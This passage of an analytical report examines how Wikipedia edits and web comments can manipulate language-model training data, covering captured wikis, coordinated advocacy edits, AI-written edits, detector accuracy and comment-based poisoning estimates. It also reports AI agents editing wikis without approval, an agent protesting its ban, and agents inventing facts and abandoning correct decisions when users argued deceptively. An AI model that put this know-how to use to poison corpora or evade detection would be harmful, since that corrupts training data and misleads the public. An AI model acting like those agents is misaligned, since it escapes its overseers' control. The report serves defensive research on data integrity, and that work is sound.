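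A reputation system could also count only judges from outside the group, such as editors with a good record on several Wikipedias. In the invented dispute, Marko's only judge would then be Iva, whose opinion has no weight. There would be no evidence behind Marko's score, so the builder could treat the page as unchecked instead of reliable.

Outside judges also need to know both the language and the subject, and few people do. Kharazian and colleagues don't speak Croatian or Serbian fluently, so they interviewed in English and used machine translation to read discussion pages. A builder could pay historians who read Croatian to check a random sample of articles on the war. That would be slow, but the administrators would have no control over the result. Dropping the whole edition would be excessive, since it had more than 200,000 articles, most of which presumably had nothing to do with Croatian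 nationalism.

### The 2021 bans on Chinese-language editors

People who want to capture a wiki first have to earn its community's trust. In September 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users involved in Chinese-language Wikipedia from all its sites and removed administrator powers from twelve others. The foundation said it was concerned about infiltration, including of positions with access to users' personal information. Kharazian and colleagues write that later press reports alleged the administrators had promoted a pro-Beijing viewpoint, interfered in elections and harassed other volunteers, in one case to the point of physical assault.

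Two years earlier, the BBC had quoted a Chinese academic article that recommended training people to become Wikipedia administrators who "can adhere to socialist values". The article is evidence that somebody had proposed the strategy, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government directed the banned users.

The foundation's stated reasons for the bans concerned people and access, not particular edits, so a dataset builder can't use them to identify which articles to distrust. Before the bans, scores based on account age or number of edits would probably have ranked these users among the most reliable on the wiki.

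Pro-Israel activists had tried a similar approach in 2008. The Committee for Accuracy in Middle East Reporting in America, a media-monitoring group, ran a campaign that suggested that editors pretend to be interested in other topics until they became administrators, then use their powers against pro-Palestinian editors. Wikipedia's administrators banned some of the participants.

### The Anti-Defamation League's accusations

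More recent accusations concern editors on the other side of that conflict. In March 2025, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *Editing for Hate*. The report accused about 30 long-standing editors of coordinating to keep criticism of Israel in articles while removing coverage of Palestinian violence.

ADL compared these editors with three other groups of 30, according to ABC 17 News. One group was active across Wikipedia, another edited articles on relations between the United States and China, and the third had edited the article on the Israel–Hamas war without breaking Wikipedia's rules. The accused editors were far more active than any of the three comparison groups. ADL said its report included "clear evidence of a coordinated campaign", according to JNS's *ADL report finds ‘clear evidence’ of anti-Israel bias among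 Wikipedia editors*. ADL also said the accused editors edited unrelated pages to avoid detection (Jewish Insider, 2025).

Higher activity is weak evidence of coordination, because people who care strongly about a subject may edit a lot without any shared plan. A better comparison would use equally active editors of the same articles, including some who support Israel. The edits to unrelated pages are also weak evidence, since most experienced editors work on more than one subject.

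The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it categorically condemns antisemitism, according to the Washington Examiner's *ADL report accuses Wikipedia editors of antisemitic bias* (2025). A foundation spokesperson called it "unfortunate" that ADL had not contacted the foundation before publishing, according to WLS-AM's *ADL report* (2025). ADL was already in a dispute with Wikipedia's editors, who in 2024 had rated it an unreliable source on the Israel–Hamas war.

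Editors had answered an earlier accusation of anti-Israel bias by pointing out that Wikipedia publicly logs every edit and administrative action to the second (The Signpost, 2024). These logs let outsiders check claims like the ADL's, but don't guarantee that anyone will act on the findings. Much of the evidence against Croatian Wikipedia's administrators, for example, was public for years.

In January 2025, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers that settles serious disputes, sanctioned several editors in this area for misconduct, including six whom ADL had criticised. In April 2026, it voted 12–0 to ban an editor known as M.Bitton, who had made more than 64,000 edits. One arbitrator called M.Bitton's conduct "deeply corrosive to the collaborative environment", according to JNS's *Wikipedia banning two anti-Israel editors a significant step, expert says*. That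 judgment is about behaviour and doesn't establish that the text M.Bitton wrote is false or biased.

### Text that stays after its author is banned

A banned editor's text can stay in an article after the ban, which matters to a corpus builder whoever is right in the dispute over Israel. The researcher Lir told JNS that banning editors "does not repair the content contamination they left behind". ADL tried to measure how much remains in *Damage Done* (2026). On six prominent articles, including those on Hamas, Zionism and the Gaza war, 91% of one banned editor's work was still in the text, according to Israel National News' *ADL* (2026). ADL also found that nobody had systematically reviewed the banned editors' work.

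The 91% figure needs a comparison with other editors' work on the same articles. Most edits by registered accounts survive anyway, as Adler and de Alfaro found on French Wikipedia, so the figure doesn't show that the surviving text is biased. It does suggest that the ban led to little cleanup.

ADL also reported that coordinated activity had fallen by about 95% since its first report, but identified 19 accounts, eleven of them new to its investigation, that it said were still slanting articles by subtler means. Those eleven had made the latest edit on about 60% of the 229 articles that at least two of the 19 had edited. The latest edit may have changed only a comma and left the rest of the page as other people wrote it, although Israel National News treats it as "effectively the page's current text".

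Repair can be slow outside political subjects too. A study of Wikipedia's citations to retracted scientific papers found a median delay of 3.68 years before editors corrected citations that predated the retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. Editors cleaning up after a ban have much less information about which sentences to check than editors responding to a retraction, which is a public notice that a specific paper is unreliable.

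Deletions are harder to undo than additions. One of ADL's examples, according to The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS* (2026), is the removal of about 24,400 characters from the Gaza war article in November 2023, including forensic evidence of atrocities on October 7. A dataset builder who drops everything a banned editor wrote would not recover this passage. To restore it from the edit history, the builder would have to decide whether the removal was censorship, as ADL argues, or a defensible cut to a long article.

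In another of ADL's examples, an editor moved much of the Hamas article's material on human rights abuses to a separate page called "Criticism of Hamas". Readers of the main article may miss this material, but a corpus that includes both pages still contains it. A program that measured the size of deletions one page at a time would wrongly count it as lost.

Dropping all text by banned accounts would also be too crude, because someone with 64,000 edits has probably made many useful ones. A builder could instead queue the surviving edits for review, starting with large deletions and changes to disputed claims.

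On a captured wiki, a list of blocked accounts would point reviewers at the wrong people. Before November 2020, Croatian Wikipedia's list would have included many of the administrators' critics but not the administrators themselves. Bans imposed from outside the edition, such as Kubura's, are more reliable, but that one came about nine years after the capture began.

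## Pro-Animal Wikipedians and coordinated edits that are accurate

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians (PAW), a loose group of volunteers, coordinate their edits, as Croatian Wikipedia's administrators and Web3's sockpuppets did. Those two groups distorted articles and hid who was working with whom, whereas PAW's members say they add only sourced facts and follow Wikipedia's rules. They write about animal welfare in articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. They have made 125 such edits on 115 pages, including the articles on McDonald's and the African Development Bank.

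Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, tried to measure how these edits influence language models. They have a stake in the answer, since Gnauck belongs to PAW, which supplied its editing records, and Brazilek works for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, which hosted the research. The paper discloses its authors' ties to animal welfare research organisations. It also recommends Wikipedia editing to advocacy groups as a cheap way to influence AI.

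The claim that the edits are factual and survived ordinary review also comes from the researchers. They replaced the names of companies and politicians with labels such as "Supermarket D" and offer the list of edits on request, so a reader can't easily check the claim. An edit's survival is weak evidence that it is accurate when few people watch the page.

### Three experiments

The team wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's welfare policy is, and 90 general questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores the supermarket has. The general questions test whether the edits influence all of a model's predictions about a company or only those about animals.

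One experiment used TrackStar, a method that compares gradients. A gradient is the set of small changes to a model's parameters that would make it better at predicting a given text. A Wikipedia section gets a high score for a question if their gradients are similar. The team took 36 animal welfare sections from PAW-edited pages and paired each with another section of the same article, such as the company's history. They scored all 72 sections using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

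On animal welfare questions, PAW sections took about 3.4 of the top five places (68%), compared with 2.5 expected by chance. On general questions they took 52%, which is no better than chance. But the other sections were about things like store locations, so the animal welfare sections would have had an advantage on animal welfare questions whoever wrote them.

Another experiment used MAGIC, which estimates how a model's predictions would change if one document had been missing from its training. The team fine-tuned (further trained) the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on 118 passages from PAW's edits and 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles. MAGIC then worked backwards through the training steps to estimate each passage's effect. The team did this with the passages in five different random orders.

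In every order, the ten most influential passages for the animal welfare questions all came from PAW. For the general questions, PAW supplied four to six of the top ten, about what chance would give. The paper describes this as no effect on unrelated questions, which is slightly too strong. PAW's average advantage was 6 to 30 times smaller on the general questions than on the animal welfare questions, but still statistically significant in four of the five orders.

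The passages that most consistently ranked highest contained specific facts and dates, such as a supermarket's 2027 commitment on cage-free eggs. Scorecard ratings and short statements of a politician's views didn't consistently rank near the top.

In the last experiment, the team fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the PAW passages and another on the random ones, then measured each copy's perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so a lower score means better predictions.

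| Model | Perplexity on PAW passages | Perplexity on random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on PAW passages | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

On the PAW passages, the model trained on them had a perplexity 32% lower than the model trained on random text, and 29% lower than the original model. The paper's abstract calls the test text "held-out", meaning it was not used in training. But the methods section doesn't describe a split between training and test text, and the team seems to have tested each model on the same passages it was trained on. Training on almost any text would produce a similar drop in perplexity on that text, and the model trained on random passages showed a 26% drop on those passages.

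None of the experiments shows whether a model's answers changed. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured predictions rather than what a chatbot says in conversation.

### From fine-tuning to a full corpus

PAW's edits made up half of the MAGIC training set but would be a tiny fraction of a real pretraining corpus. If the 118 passages average 300 tokens, they total about 35,000 tokens, or six billionths of the *Olmo 3* mix.

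Brazilek and colleagues argue that this dilution matters less than it seems, because developers often give Wikipedia extra weight and train on it several times. Their estimate is:

dilution = tokens in the large model's corpus / (extra weight × number of passes × tokens in the small model's corpus)

The result is about 1.7 with 15 trillion tokens for a leading model, a weight of 3, three passes, and one trillion tokens for the small model. After further arguments, they settle on a range of two to five.

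The last number in the formula is a problem because the small model's measured response came from fine-tuning on 236 passages, not from pretraining on a trillion tokens. At 300 tokens a passage, the fine-tuning set held about 71,000 tokens, and the same formula gives a dilution of roughly 24 million. That figure shouldn't be taken literally either, since fine-tuning and pretraining change a model in different ways, but the experiments don't support a range of two to five.

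Brazilek and colleagues also point out that news sites and press releases repeat many of the same facts, which would reinforce the edits. But a Wikipedia edit about a broken cage-free pledge adds less if a model would learn about it from the trade press anyway.

They also argue that the edits appear in articles with plenty of other text about the same companies, which could help a model associate those companies with animal welfare. The experiments don't test this, because the team used extracted passages instead of whole articles.

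Brazilek and colleagues also argue that larger models memorise more. However, *Assert, don't describe*, which reports a similar fine-tuning test on animal welfare text, found a 1-billion-parameter Llama model easier to influence than a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In that test, concrete writing also shifted the models away from pro-animal answers, although concrete passages had the most influence in the MAGIC experiment. A model can get better at predicting facts about egg production without its values changing, so the reference to "LLM values" in the paper's subtitle overstates the evidence.

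Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can create a backdoor doesn't fill the gap. Their poisoned documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas most of PAW's passages concern different companies or people. The poisoned documents also held perhaps ten times as much text as PAW's edits.

A better test would be to pretrain two models on the same corpus, one with PAW's edits and one with the revisions just before them, and ask both the same questions. The earlier text is available in the edit history. Brazilek and colleagues avoided it because it overlaps with the edited text and would weaken the contrast, but that overlap would make the comparison fair. The edits may well affect a model's answers about a little-covered company, but nobody has measured by how much.

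### What counts as poisoning

Official definitions don't settle whether PAW's edits are poisoning. *Data poisoning*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST, describes an attack in which "an adversary controls part of the training data". *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act refers to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set". Neither requires the text to be false or explains who counts as an adversary.

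A separate field of research, on algorithmic collective action, treats much the same activity as legitimate. It studies how users coordinate changes to shared data to steer a model. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) presents this as a complement to regulation. According to *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), it is technically close to data poisoning but "not inherently adversarial". *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) likewise places it closest to targeted poisoning when it is viewed as an attack. Because the method is the same, whether an observer calls it poisoning or collective action depends largely on what they think of the goal.

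Four criteria could separate the cases:

| Case | False text | Concealment | Intent to influence models | Breach of site rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAW's edits | None reported | Unclear | Likely for some members | None established |
| Web3's edits on AGRA | In part | Yes | No evidence | Yes |
| Croatian Wikipedia's administrators | Yes | In part | No evidence | Yes, but they controlled enforcement |
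| The invented Tarnwick edit | Arguably none | Yes | Unknown | Yes, if paid |
| Trigger phrases on quiet pages | Not necessarily | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary vandalism | Often | Seldom | Seldom | Yes |

Using *falsehood* as the criterion would clear PAW, but it would also clear the Tarnwick edit and the removal of AGRA's "Evaluation" section, because neither added a plainly false sentence to the article.

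*Intent to influence models* gives the strangest results, because it would include at least the PAW members who share the paper's aims and exclude the Croatian administrators, who did far more damage to the text. Some animal advocates are open about this motive. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* argues that the moment when AI systems take over training their successors "may be our last chance" to influence animal welfare into the far future. But as with the Tarnwick edit, the edit history doesn't record the motive.

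*Breach of site rules* fits most of the cases, but it fails when the people distorting the articles also enforce the rules. It is also less clear how it applies to PAW. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy bans "meatpuppetry", which means recruiting people to influence decisions on the site, and tells closely connected editors to disclose the connection when they work on the same articles. In the comments on *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong, one reader warned that PAW could violate this rule. Another replied that the rule concerns bringing supporters into a dispute and doesn't stop people from inviting others to a themed project.

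The ban on Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, supports the second reading. Sanger had tried to start a project on "intellectual diversity" and recruited followers from outside Wikipedia to help change its rules. In a July 2026 article on Techdirt's *wikipedia* page, the Wikipedia editor Britta Gustafson explains that the outside recruiting was a bannable offence, though the project was not, because such recruiting selects who takes part and keeps other editors from seeing how participants were invited. PAW's 125 edits are spread over 115 pages, so they don't look like an attempt to outvote anyone.

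*Concealment* matters because reviewers judge two accounts differently if they know the accounts are working together. Brazilek and colleagues don't say whether PAW's members declare their membership on Wikipedia. Similar groups vary in how open they are. *WikiProject Effective Altruism* asks participants to add themselves to a page on Wikipedia. Kessinger and Kevin, in *Hive Slack Threads*, a newsletter for animal advocates, announced a "private informal working group" of Wikipedia editors, which may or may not be PAW. Concealment alone is too broad a test, since it would also include people who hide their identity for safety.

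The most workable definition of poisoning probably requires both that someone intends to change what models say and that they hide something a reviewer would need to know. On the available evidence, PAW's edits don't meet this definition. Web3's edits don't either, since there is no sign that the firm was thinking about models, but a corpus builder would still want to repair the AGRA article. A filter that caught only poisoning in this strict sense would miss much of the worst text.

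### Ordinary editing or organised selection

Wikipedia depends on people who write about what they care about. Railway enthusiasts write the railway articles, and nobody calls that manipulation. PAW's defenders on LessWrong cited the article on Assured Food Standards, a British farm certification scheme, which documents cases of animal abuse on certified farms. They couldn't confirm that PAW had written the passage on abuse, but they argued that it makes the article more representative. Companies already have staff and agencies to make them look good, so volunteers who add documented criticism may bring an article closer to balance.

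The opposing view is that true statements can mislead through which ones are included. One LessWrong reader objected that Wikipedia is supposed to describe its subjects neutrally and not be a "propaganda tool". Brazilek and colleagues support this concern when they write that models learn how prominent a topic is, as well as facts, and that PAW's volunteers deliberately make animal welfare more prominent. They also suggest that scaling up to several hundred edits would strengthen the effect. If the meat industry did the same, the corpus would reflect which side had more volunteers.

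Critics make the same complaint about other causes. The Washington Examiner's *Wikipedia donations go toward paying liberal activists to rewrite articles* reports that groups funded by the Wikimedia Foundation know Wikipedia influences AI and want to use that influence. It names Art+Feminism, which received roughly $405,000 from the foundation for 2024 to 2025.

Wikipedia's "due weight" rule offers a way to decide between these views because it ties the space a topic gets to its coverage in reliable sources. Suppose an editor adds 150 words about hens to a 1,000-word article on a restaurant chain, making 13% of the new text about hens. If only 1% of the chain's coverage in reliable sources concerns animal welfare, the article now gives the subject too much space, but if the share is 15%, the old article gave it too little. Brazilek and colleagues report no such comparison for any of the 115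 pages, and without one, neither side can show that it is right.

### What a coordination detector would do

Most edit-history signals would make PAW's edits look good. The edits add text, so their deletion size is small. They survive, so the accounts gain reputation and the revert risk is probably low. A map of shared pages, like the one for the Russo-Ukrainian war article, would show little overlap, because at most ten of the 125 edits were to a page that the group had already edited.

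Comparing the wording of edits would work better, because dozens of the edits add passages on the same subject to similar articles. But it would also pick up everyone else who writes about cage-free eggs, including vets, journalism students and egg producers' staff.

If the detector flagged PAW, it would correctly detect coordination. The result would be a false positive if the builder then treated that coordination as proof of poisoning.

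That mistake could harm the volunteers if the list became public. In one real case, the Anti-Defamation League flagged 30 editors as coordinating. According to a letter from Wasserman Schultz's office (2025), which sided with the league, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee had restricted eight editors in the same subject area, five of them on the league's list. The committee had therefore restricted only one in six of the editors the league named, although it was judging conduct rather than coordination. Later that year, the House Oversight Committee (2025) asked the Wikimedia Foundation for documents on individual volunteers who had broken Wikipedia's rules, as part of an investigation into organised efforts to bias articles. Volunteers who had broken no rule might reasonably stop editing if they expected to end up on such a list.

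What the corpus loses depends on what the builder removes. Dropping all 115 pages would remove the whole article on McDonald's because of one passage. Cutting only PAW's passages would remove less, but those passages record which companies promised to change how they treat animals and which fell behind. A filter that removed them but missed quiet deletions like the Tarnwick edit would make the corpus more favorable to companies that want to hide unflattering information.

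## Edits written by AI

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians needed a group of volunteers to make 125 edits. A language model can draft that many in minutes. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, could also post them and keep the accounts active. In *WikipediaBot*, Sharevski and Jachim (2020) gave an early warning that software could make plausible edits from many accounts. They built a prototype but made no edits on the live site.

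Many edit-history signals depend on convincing manipulation taking effort. A firm used to have to pay somebody to write good prose, and somebody had to make hundreds of harmless corrections before an account looked trustworthy. Software can now do both cheaply, which weakens some signals much more than others.

### How much text comes from chatbots

Automated detection flagged about 20% of new English Wikipedia articles and drafts as AI-written in late 2025, and 15 to 16% in early 2026. The drop could mean that fewer people were using chatbots or that chatbot text had become harder to recognise.

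In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline against adding chatbot-written text. They still allow AI-assisted translation and minor copyediting, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), so an edit correctly flagged for AI use may not break the rules.

Wiki Education, a non-profit that brings students and academics to Wikipedia, runs its participants' edits through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. Its post *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022, or about 6%. Because chatbots often cite sources that don't support the text, staff remove each flagged passage and ask the author to check every claim against the cited source. The passage can go back if the sources support the claims. Wiki Education says it has no good way to find out how much AI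 text Pangram misses.

Citations in AI-written edits can look convincing. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes an AI-written passage in an article about a beetle that cited real but irrelevant German and French sources. The French one was about a different creature.

An AI-text flag is weak evidence of motive. If 5% of new articles are paid and a detector flags 15% of new articles, at most a third of the flagged articles can be paid, even if AI wrote every paid article. Many of the others will come from people who wanted help with their writing.

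Wikipedia administrators can quickly delete some AI-written articles under a rule described in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. A high detector score alone isn't sufficient grounds, according to 林. The volunteers' cleanup guide recommends checking the sources, the article's first version and the author's other recent additions, so people already use the edit history to investigate AI text.

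### Detectors on real editing tasks

Most tests of AI-text detectors use text generated from a simple prompt, such as a request for an article on a given subject. Editors more often ask a chatbot to continue a paragraph, summarise an article or make a biased sentence neutral. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on these tasks in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. It pairs each of 152,910 texts from six language models with a human-written one, so guessing would be right about half the time.

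| Text and detectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole articles from a simple prompt, four ready-made detectors | over 93% |
| Editing tasks, the same four detectors | 47–73% |
| Editing tasks, detectors trained on the same task | 80–92% |
| Single sentences made neutral, detectors trained on the same task | about 65% |

The first two rows cover only English text from one model, GPT-4o. The detectors in the last two rows were trained on the same task and the same model's output that they were tested on, an advantage a corpus builder wouldn't have. When detectors were trained on one task and tested on the others, their accuracy was often close to chance. Detectors trained on text from simple prompts relied heavily on superficial clues such as section formatting.

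Even a detector with 85% accuracy isn't reliable enough for automatic filtering. If its errors are split evenly between false positives and false negatives, and 15% of the text is AI-written, half of its flags will be wrong.

The single-sentence result is the most relevant to quiet manipulation. If somebody had used a chatbot for the Tarnwick edit, a detector would have had only one bland sentence to classify, or no text at all if the edit had only deleted material.

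The study didn't include Pangram, and its language models, such as GPT-4o, were old by late 2026. Its accuracy figures may not apply to newer models or detectors, but Quaremba and colleagues do show that a high score on whole articles is weak evidence of good performance on small edits.

### The OpenAI agents on Wikimedia's sites

In September 2026, Reuters reported that a large group of OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a small German wiki, earlier that year. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that report, according to Fortune (2026). The agents had found a flaw in the wiki and used the site as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits in about two months, according to Business Today (2026), and signed about half of them with names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

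After reports of agents misusing other websites, the Wikimedia Foundation searched its own sites for similar activity, focusing on OpenAI's agents. On 5 October 2026, it announced that it had found edits by agents it believed were OpenAI's. Wikimedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves them, but no one had disclosed or approved these agents.

Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation said the edits "were not published to pages with visibility to general readers" and that almost all were tests. Most were in sandboxes, pages for trying out edits. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, possibly to make it fetch data from other websites, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026).

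This wasn't corpus poisoning. Nothing in the statement suggests that the agents were trying to change what a model would learn, and corpus builders mostly use article pages, so sandbox text would seldom reach a model. In *Wikimedia Foundation*, Greig (2026) reports that the foundation also found no evidence that the agents had used its sites to coordinate or had stolen information. OpenAI didn't respond to Greig's requests for comment.

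The case is more useful as evidence about detection, because the foundation was concerned about how much work it took to find these agents even though they weren't posing as ordinary article editors. The foundation also warned that agents might make misleading edits at scale, which volunteers would have to find and undo.

### Which signals weaken

*Spelling and style* lose the most value as signals when a chatbot writes the edits. Many vandalism detectors look for insults, odd capital letters or clumsy wording, and a chatbot produces none of these unless asked to. The multilingual revert-risk model's training edits date from the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so they include little if any fluent chatbot text. Chatbots are also less likely to make slips like the "Stretegy" heading in the AGRA article. They have their own habits of phrasing, but these change with each new model.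 According to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), volunteers have had to keep changing the clues they look for.

*Edit size* should remain more useful, although nobody seems to have measured how AI affects it. The Tarnwick edit would still remove 1,378 bytes whoever wrote the replacement. But if honest editors use chatbots to polish whole paragraphs, a program that compares words will report many more large deletions, and the harmful ones will be harder to find among them. Burying criticism under favourable material, which deletes nothing, also becomes easier, because software can quickly write text that might take a person a day or more.

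Timing works well for detecting careless operators. The edits on DseWiki averaged about 250 a day, which would stand out on any small wiki. But an operator who uses software to spread edits over months would leave a pattern much like an ordinary editor's. An attacker who wants to change thousands of pages just before a snapshot still has to work fast, and the site's limits on how quickly an account can edit still apply when AI writes the edits.

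AI-written edits may make writing style less reliable for linking accounts. One operator can have a model write differently for each account, which would hide habits like the missing space after a full stop that once connected two sockpuppets. Strangers who use the same chatbot may also start to write alike. If hundreds of honest newcomers use the edit comment "fixed grammar and improved clarity" because a chatbot suggested it, a detector that compares comments will produce false matches. Both effects are plausible, but the tests described earlier didn't measure either one.

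An editor's choice of pages is harder to disguise. Block evaders tended to return to pages they had edited before, and a company that wants to remove a mention of a court fine has to edit the page it appears on, whatever software it uses.

*Account history* is less useful when it's just a count of edits. To edit the articles about the war in Ukraine, for example, an account needs 500 edits and 30 days' experience. At two minutes per correction, a person would need about 17 hours to reach 500. An AI agent would save an attacker nearly all of that work, but the attacker would still have to wait 30 days. Waiting periods therefore slow down an attacker who needs accounts immediately, but they do little to stop one who prepared 50 accounts last year.

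A reputation score based on surviving text has a related problem, because an agent can earn it honestly. If the agent makes 500 useful corrections, other editors should keep them. The score is then an accurate measure of the account's past, but it doesn't predict what the operator will do next.

There is one public example of an agent building such a record. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes how, in 2026, editors blocked an agent that had been writing Wikipedia articles, including ones on long-term bets and AI safety methods. The agent then published blog posts complaining about the ban, although its operator admitted that he "might have suggested" the subject, according to Gizmodo. The case shows that editors can catch such an account, but an operator who wanted to stay hidden wouldn't let an agent blog about its edits.

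Cited sources need more checking because AI can produce the source as well as the edit. The French technology news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that consist largely of AI-generated text. According to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), French Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, or about 14 per site. Truong's *IA et faux médias* (2026) reports that Wikimédia France is working with Next on a moderation tool for such references.

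Most editors who added these links may not have known what the sites were, as with links to the Pravda network. Still, a list of such sites gives a corpus builder a signal that doesn't depend on the account or its writing style. The list would need constant updates because manipulators can set up new sites.

### AI agents as investigators

AI agents could help defenders too. Few volunteers have time to open every source behind an edit and read the account's earlier edits, but an agent could do this for thousands of edits. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do such work, using a benchmark that covers three kinds of moderation, including reviews of suspicious Wikipedia edits.

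Each Wikipedia task begins with a ticket that describes an invented edit to a real but obscure article. The agent can browse an offline copy of Wikipedia, then must approve, flag, revert or escalate the edit. The ticket often makes the wrong answer look right. In one case, a user with a two-year-old account changes a description of an antitrust fine to "a negotiated agreement" and says the change makes the tone more neutral. The agent should flag this edit, which is much like the Tarnwick one. The clues are that 85% of the account's edits are about the drug industry and that articles on similar companies describe such penalties in detail.

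The researchers tested eight models on 35 Wikipedia tasks, seven of each kind. An exact answer scored 1 and an acceptable alternative scored 0.8.

| Type of case | What the agent had to recognise | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-reference | Another article contradicts a plausible claim | 76.6% |
| False alarm | A filter has flagged a good edit | 73.6% |
| Disinformation | A real scholarly source doesn't support the claim | 63.8% |
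| Conflict of interest | An affiliated account is softening criticism | 45.6% |
| Coordinated editing | Three accounts are pushing an article the same way within a short time | 10.2% |
| All cases | | 53.9% |

In one coordinated case, three accounts edit a safety-critical article about a disaster. Neither account age nor any single edit reveals the coordination, so the agent has to notice that the edits push in the same direction at about the same time. The agents did worse on these cases than if they had chosen among the four verdicts at random, which would have scored at least 25%, so something about the tickets seems to have led them towards the wrong answer.

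In one of the false alarms, an automatic filter flags a ten-year-old account's edit about a business cartel. The account has made 8,200 edits on many subjects, and this one is accurate and properly sourced, so the agent should approve it. The agents lost about a quarter of the available credit on cases like this.

Together, these two scores suggest that automatic filtering would work poorly. If they roughly represent 10% recall and a 26% false positive rate, an edit the agent rejects is less likely to be part of a coordinated campaign than one picked at random. That comparison is probably too harsh, because the false-alarm cases were deliberately difficult and an agent could have suspected a coordinated edit but chosen the wrong response. The coordinated score also comes from only seven cases.

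The agents also investigated very little. On average, they visited about 30% of the pages they needed, and most of that 30% came from the page that opened automatically. Many of their correct verdicts must therefore have come from the ticket's wording or a general tendency towards caution. With hints about where to look, the share of needed pages visited rose by 3.2 percentage points, but the average decision score on Wikipedia tasks didn't improve.

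The best model on the Wikipedia tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 62.3%, and GPT-5.1 scored 54.9%. Stronger models were available by the end of 2026 and may do better. The setup also made coordination harder to find than it would be for a corpus builder, who has the full revision records. An ordinary program could first search those records for accounts that share unusual pages, sources or editing times. The agent would then see the group's edits together and could focus on checking whether the sources support them. Sakib and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

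A person would still need to check the agent's reasons, because 12.6% of the runs across all three kinds of moderation contained invented facts, such as details from pages the agent had never opened. Agents were also easy to talk out of correct decisions. In the benchmark's shopping and Reddit tasks, the GPT model reversed 60% of its correct decisions after a deceptive appeal from the user. An agent that reviews wiki edits would face the same risk, because manipulators write the edit comments and can argue their case on discussion pages.

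## Comment sections and other text without an edit history

Even with perfect use of Wikipedia's edit history, a builder would check very little of a typical corpus. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the tokens in the final mix for *Olmo 3*. Code from GitHub, which also has a public history of changes, supplies 6.9%. Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supply 76%. Most of these pages have no revision record or reviewers, and often no reliable author.

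Suppose a local blog reported the court fine against the invented Tarnwick Solvents, and years later somebody adds a comment below the post: "This was overturned on appeal." The page shows a date and a name, and the commenter can make up the name. Outsiders can't look up what else that person has posted. If the blogger deletes the comment, no revert appears anywhere.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would reach a training corpus, using a method they call HalfLife.

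### From a comment form to a corpus

HalfLife multiplies the chances of getting through three stages:

- The page must accept comments. The team scanned 181,857 pages from a 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them.
- The comment must survive extraction, the step that turns a page's code into plain text. About 71.9% did.
- The page must survive filtering. Rules about things like length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder. Together, the filters kept 5.5%.

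chance of inclusion = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The team simulated the injections by replacing existing comments in stored copies of pages with question-and-answer pairs that averaged 37.5 words. They posted nothing on live sites, but they checked that automated posting worked on their own private copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform.

The filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment is kept depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than poisoned pages. A comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter.

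The 0.13% is the chance for a randomly chosen page, but most pages have no comments, and an attacker would skip those. On pages with comments, about 4% of injections reach the corpus, so 250 poisoned pages, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor, would take roughly 6,300 comments. But a 37-word comment holds only about 50 tokens, far fewer than the documents in the backdoor experiments.

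Several assumptions favour the attacker. The comments that the team replaced had already passed any spam filter or moderator, and a new comment might not. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts from people without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have an overall inclusion rate of about 0.03%. The crawler also has to return to the page after the comment is posted.

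The estimate might not carry over to other corpora either, because it comes from one set of tools. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three extraction programs on the same crawl and applied the same filters to each output. Only 39% of the pages that survived filtering did so with more than one program.

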